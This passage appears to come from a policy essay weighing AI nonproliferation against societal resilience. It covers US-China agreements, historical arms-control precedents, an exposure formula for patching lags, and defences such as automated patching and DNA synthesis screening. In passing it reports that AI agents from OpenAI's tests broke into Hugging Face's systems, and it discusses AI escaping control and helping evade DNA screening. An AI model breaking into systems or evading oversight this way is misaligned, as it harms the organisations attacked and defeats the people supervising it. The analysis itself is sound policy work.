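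| Subject | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Statements by both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent expects it |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's account |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's account, without details |

Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. It would also be extremely hard to verify, because an outside inspector can't easily tell whether an officer considered an AI's advice or just pressed a button.

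The incident channel is more practical. In July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems, and four days later OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models. If the victim had been a Chinese company, its government might have suspected an American attack, and a quick explanation could have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding. But a government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel will depend on developers noticing and reporting incidents.

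None of the agreed measures limits training, counts chips or admits inspectors. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The American rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, the second day of the international summit Trump attended in Shenzhen. The two governments can talk about incidents while competing over chips, but a regime like Barnett's would require them to show each other where their chips are.

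States may find it easier to cooperate against criminals and terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all states, even fierce rivals, have an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. China's draft export controls of October 2026 give this some support. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities, citing the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

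It is doubtful that China's draft export controls would restrain open models much. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 technologies but exempts anything already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The draft also leaves out access through websites and apps. A company that sells a specialised hacking tool abroad might need permission, or be unable to get it, while one that publishes a general model with similar capabilities could face a lighter process. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after China proposed the controls.

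The shared interest is also limited because some states work with criminals. If the FBI is right about the October 2026 theft from Binance, North Korea gains from capable hacking models and from the launderers who handle the proceeds. China and the United States might both want to keep such models from gangs while developing them for their own intelligence agencies. An agreement on non-state groups could still help, for example if each country shut down services that foreign criminals use, but it wouldn't stop states from misusing AI themselves.

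### Uranium, germs and encryption

People who think states can control AI often point to nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, and inspectors check that member states without nuclear weapons don't divert material to bombs. Alliances and political pressure also discouraged many countries from seeking them. Inspection helped because every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to produce and possible to measure.

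The history of nuclear non-proliferation supports controlling large clusters of chips. It also shows that partial success can be valuable and that inspectors can miss things. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, which led to stricter inspections later. The comparison with uranium fits model weights poorly, though, because weights can be copied. A developer that gives them away still has them, and so does everyone who downloaded them.

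Barnett cites another nuclear precedent, the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep mistrust. This is good evidence that rivals can let each other's inspectors into sensitive sites when both consider the alternative worse. But hiding a few warheads would not have changed the balance much, because each country still had thousands, while a single hidden training run or stolen file might matter far more.

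The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen without inspection. It came into force in 1975 and banned a whole class of weapons, but it had no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and then expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

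Biological laboratories are hard to inspect because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and data centres pose a similar problem because they can train harmless or dangerous models. The Soviet Union's secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention is therefore a strong warning against relying on an unverified promise about military AI. But it doesn't show that such promises are worthless, since most countries appear to have kept to the convention, and a public ban makes it harder for a government to recruit scientists or defend its conduct if exposed.

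Encryption, which scrambles information so that only the intended reader can understand it, is the closest parallel to published weights. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a weapon and mostly limited exported software to 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion such keys, and in 1995 a French researcher found the right one in eight days using spare computers. Meanwhile, anybody with an internet connection could get PGP, a much stronger program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released in 1991. Supporters exported its source code as a printed book, because the controls didn't cover books. The government abandoned most of the restrictions in 2000.

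The encryption case suggests that export controls won't keep a useful file inside a country for long once the public has it. It is weaker evidence about a model whose developer never releases the weights. One programmer could write PGP, but a frontier model still takes thousands of chips to train, so governments have a chance to act before the weights exist. There is also a stronger reason to control a model that writes exploits, because it helps attackers as well as defenders, whereas encryption mainly protects people.

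The controls on encryption exports also did some harm that outlasted them. Many websites and browsers continued to support the weak export versions, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could force them to use those versions. A restriction on AI could do similar damage if law-abiding defenders abroad had to use weaker models while criminals downloaded stronger ones.

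## Defences that do not depend on who builds the model

Safety frameworks, laws on developers and agreements between states are all meant to limit who has a dangerous model. The main alternative is to accept that most capabilities will spread and try to reduce the harm they do afterwards. Once a hospital has repaired a flaw in its scanners, an attacker can't exploit that flaw with either a stolen American model or a downloaded Chinese one. But repairs take time, so this approach depends heavily on how long the ability to find such flaws stays scarce.

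### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For hacking, Toner suggests training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building the best AI into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, Toner's suggestions include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring.

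Toner opposes indefinite nonproliferation because, as a capability gets cheaper, controls on it become more intrusive and less effective. But Toner also thinks many supporters of open models end their argument too early, because showing that a ban would fail does not prevent attacks.

Toner does support short delays. Developers already create such a delay when they keep their newest models closed. Society can also gain time by forecasting a capability earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps novices. In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

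Many people who call for nonproliferation may want something similar. Toner finds that, when pressed, they often favour delaying open releases by a year or two and protecting model weights from theft. They also tend to worry about AI escaping human control at least as much as about terrorists using it, but they talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable.

Toner accepts that adaptation may fail. She would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no time to adapt. The argument also covers only misuse. People have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

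### One threat, followed from model to damage

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a model to its harmful effects into five stages. Its running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages tailored to a particular person.

| Stage | What happens in the example | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write such messages | Training the model to refuse |
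| Diffusion | A criminal gets access to it | Staged release, monitored accounts |
| Use | The criminal writes to employees of an arms manufacturer | Avoidance: keep staff names and contact details private |
| Initial harm | An employee is fooled, and the criminal reaches secret files | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious emails, require a colleague's approval to open the files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | Remedy: plant false documents among the real ones |

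Measures at the first two stages change which capabilities exist or who has them, and they usually need the developer's cooperation. Bernardi and colleagues use the word "adaptation" only for measures at the last three stages. The manufacturer can take most of these later measures itself, and they work just as well against a human con artist.

Several measures can together greatly reduce the damage a criminal does, even if none of them comes close to stopping the criminal alone. Suppose that hiding contact details halves the number of scam messages that reach staff, training cuts the share of staff who are fooled from 2% to 0.5%, and false documents halve the damage from each theft. The expected damage then falls to a sixteenth of what it was (½ × ¼ × ½).

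Restricting a model also hinders legitimate uses, a problem these measures mostly avoid. A filter that blocks questions about viruses may stop a terrorist, but it also gets in the way of students and people trying to cure diseases. Bernardi and colleagues therefore see adaptation partly as a way to let more people use capable models safely.

Resilience can be defined as the capacity to keep adapting by repeatedly identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking the results. Carrying out responses can be very slow. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were well understood.

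### How long people stay exposed

Let T be the time defenders need, counted from when a closed model first shows a capability, and let L be the lag before an open-weight model has it. Then

exposure = T − L

or zero if the defence is finished first. A forecast that lets defenders start early reduces the exposure by the length of the warning. Measured lags vary, but six months, or about 183 days, is a reasonable figure for hacking.

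Google has shipped security updates for Chrome every week since 2023, according to *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026). Patching a flaw in health care can take much longer, 491 days on average against 60 to 90 days in most other industries, Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, said in August 2025 (CyberScoop, *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*). The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations found that the COVID-19 vaccines it examined took 326 to 706 days from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency authorisation (CEPI, 2022).

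| Defence | Time needed | Exposure with a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Browser with weekly updates | 7 days | None |
| Patching in most industries | 60 to 90 days | None |
| Patching in health care | 491 days | 308 days |
| COVID-19 vaccines | 326 to 706 days | 143 to 523 days |

The browser's result applies to flaws that defenders find and fix during the lag. After the lag, each new fix can show attackers where a flaw is. The fastest attack in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment took 12 hours, so someone who received a fix a week after its publication could be exposed for six and a half days, and exposed again after the next fix. In September 2026 Google halved the time between Chrome's full releases to two weeks. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Fresher features, faster fixes*, explain that AI tools and outside reports are producing more fixes and that shorter cycles make the fixes easier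 to manage. Businesses that can't update that often may still choose a version with less frequent full releases.

Hospitals have good reasons for being slow to install patches. They run all day and night, many of their devices are old and specialised, and someone has to take a machine out of service to test a patch on it. Staff can reduce the danger sooner by moving old machines onto a separate network, but that doesn't fix the flaws in them.

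The vaccine figures are too optimistic because they are based on work starting when the lag does. A developer can't design a vaccine for an engineered virus before knowing which virus the attacker has chosen. During the lag, it can only make general preparations, such as readying factories and studying whole families of viruses.

An Ebola outbreak in 2026 shows how much that preparation helps. In mid-May, the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Ebola virus. There was no approved vaccine, but scientists could build on earlier work with related viruses. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that the Serum Institute of India made trial doses two weeks after getting the materials, and that two vaccines were in early human trials by day 100.

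Testing took much longer. A trial of whether the first vaccine designed for the virus prevents disease began on 30 November, 197 days after the declaration. By then the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). About 620,000 doses exist, but nobody yet knows whether they work. If developers had started on the first day of a six-month lag and taken 197 days to begin this trial, the lag would already have ended.

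CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation within 100 days of identifying a threat. That would be a big improvement, but an outbreak can kill many people in 100 days, so defences that work whichever pathogen an attacker chooses, such as stockpiled masks, matter more at the start.

### What defenders have built by late 2026

The American government has paid for AI that repairs software automatically. In the final of a two-year competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code for planted flaws. *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, from ARPA-H, the health research agency that joined the project, reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11 of them. The organisers required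 all seven teams to publish their systems, so defenders don't need an AI company's permission to use them.

These systems write patches, but a hospital's main difficulty is installing them. A second programme, UPGRADE, addresses this with up to $43 million for ten teams. Some are building digital copies of medical devices, so that staff can test a patch without switching off the real machine. ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats* gives the goal as securing equipment in days instead of months. If the programme succeeds, a six-month lag will give hospitals more than enough time. However, the money pays for developing the tools, and thousands of hospitals would still have to adopt them.

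Defences against biological attack have concentrated on companies that make DNA to order. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, adds that the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems and that violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

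The policy arrived 15 months late and takes full effect only in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, although two bills in Congress could extend screening to them. It also requires new benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, to refuse jobs that a verified screening system hasn't approved. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that older machines remain in use and that people can alter DNA without ordering any. Her comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science.

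Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on screening too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers.

The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues, 2026). If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, a supplier chosen at random would have a 72% chance of catching a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). Someone who needed three such orders from randomly chosen suppliers would have about a 2% chance of getting all three. But a buyer who knew which suppliers don't screen could order from one of them, so Sentinel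 Bio also wants policies that leave attackers uncertain.

New ways of assembling DNA from short pieces, and AI agents that can help people evade screening, have already made the screening of DNA orders a weaker defence. Monrad and colleagues no longer consider screening gene-length orders sufficient by itself. They also know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop DNA synthesisers.

Disease outbreaks are being reported sooner. CEPI estimates that the delay between the first case and a report to the World Health Organization was three months in the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, one month for COVID-19 and under two weeks for Bundibugyo. If cases double every two weeks, an outbreak reported after two weeks rather than three months is about 45 times smaller when the response begins. But detection remains patchy. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda,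 2026) notes that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

### Whether governments need extraordinary powers

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) admires that argument but doubts that it holds for the most serious risks. He accepts that new technologies usually start a contest between attack and defence that settles down without destroying the world, but worries that AI could start improving itself, which cars and power stations never did. He cites Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who gives a 60% chance that this will begin by 2028.

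Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. As they describe Thompson's view, AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't expect, and this justifies extraordinary rules to stop companies selling products that are too dangerous. They call a government measure more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

- It restricts an activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm.
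- It limits the freedom of people who aren't responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making laws.

Officials issued the June 2026 export order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to a technique for bypassing safeguards. Customers lost access to both models, and Congress did not vote on the order.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out such measures, but they expect them to escalate. If open-weight models are only months behind, a government that is serious about nonproliferation would eventually have to control which models and research anyone may publish. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say in advance where they would stop. They also consider the approach brittle, since a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it and leave an unprepared society exposed.

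Advocates of resilience cite the early internet as evidence. Teenagers could knock major websites offline, and computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage. Companies responded by improving their browsers, paying people to report flaws and getting better at patching, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws far faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders have gained more from them than attackers have.

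That history is encouraging, but the older tools are only partly comparable to newer AI models. Most of them find places where a program fails, and a skilled person then has to turn the failure into an attack. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can also do much of that second step. Automating it helps defenders less than attackers, because defenders can often fix a flaw without writing an exploit for it.

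Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have a poor record on resilience. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company almost overnight. The funding record supports them. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) found that investment in research on vaccines, treatments and tests for pandemics was falling and that the 100-day target was still out of reach in many areas. Even during the Bundibugyo emergency, donors had by late August disbursed only $333.2 million of the $518 million sought. NIST may also not get the funding it needs for its new duties on DNA screening.

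This is a serious problem for relying on resilience alone. But it doesn't make long-term nonproliferation any more workable, and some defences need little from governments. Google, for example, can speed up Chrome's updates by itself, although no company sells a product that prepares a whole country for a pandemic.

### Attacks that resilience may not stop

The balance between attack and defence varies with the target, and vaccines are much harder to distribute than software patches. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make all of these harder to get. This is a good reason to improve screening now, but it is less reassuring when the attacker has a state laboratory or help from an experienced scientist.

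Defenders also need good models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave them to selected organisations, but Kapoor and Narayanan worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack the staff to use such a model even when offered one. Restrictions on models can also slow defenders down, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on its systems. Vetted access for security staff partly solves this problem. So do open-weight models, since no provider can stop a defender from using them, but attackers can use them too.

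Progress may also become too fast for anyone to adapt. If a new dangerous capability appears every four months and hospitals need 16 months to respond to each, they will have about four unfinished defences at any time, or eight if the interval falls to two months. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments about what it can't do will be irrelevant. Today's patching times would then be a poor guide to whether defenders could keep up, unless AI sped up their work as much as it sped up AI progress.

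An AI that acts against its developers' wishes is even harder to defend against, because the newest model can be dangerous before it has spread at all. L is then zero, and defenders have no time to prepare. Hugging Face had no warning period in July 2026, when agents from OpenAI's own tests broke into its systems. Ordinary precautions such as narrow permissions, separate backups and patched software would still help, since they limit what any intruder can do, human or not. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest requiring human approval of high-stakes decisions and removing harmful AI systems from positions of power. These measures suit a gradual loss of control, but they offer much less protection against a system that can outwit the people supervising it.

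### How restraint and resilience depend on each other

In the exposure formula, restraint increases the lag (L) and resilience reduces the time taken to patch (T). To eliminate the 308 days of exposure in health care through restraint alone, developers and governments would have to extend the lag from six months to 16, much longer than any AISI has measured recently. With the lag unchanged, hospitals would have to patch within six months, which is still twice as long as most other industries take. Each delay eventually ends, but faster patching would also help against the next capability.

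But delaying wide access to a model helps defenders who can't speed up. Each extra month goes to every hospital, power company and government agency at once, including those that have no security staff and have never heard of the model. The delay helps most when defenders use it, so a developer that withholds a model should tell them what the model can do. Outside tests and incident reports, which some laws on developers already require, can provide part of that warning.

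Restraint can also backfire if it keeps a model from the people doing the repairs. If it adds two months to the lag but delays repairs by three months because security firms can't use the best tools, exposure lasts a month longer. A restriction can avoid this by giving defenders quick, reliable access.

Some defences need developers to cooperate. Google DeepMind has built a prototype that hides a watermark in proteins designed by AI, which could help DNA suppliers judge suspicious orders. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a response to people who use biological AI tools to evade screening. But a supplier can't find a watermark if the model's developer never added one, and someone with the weights of an open model might be able to remove the watermarking.

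A developer can also use progress on defence to decide when to stop withholding a model. It could wait until most of the serious flaws the model had found were patched and users had installed the updates, rather than waiting a fixed number of weeks. The open-source repairs were far from that point when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November 2026.
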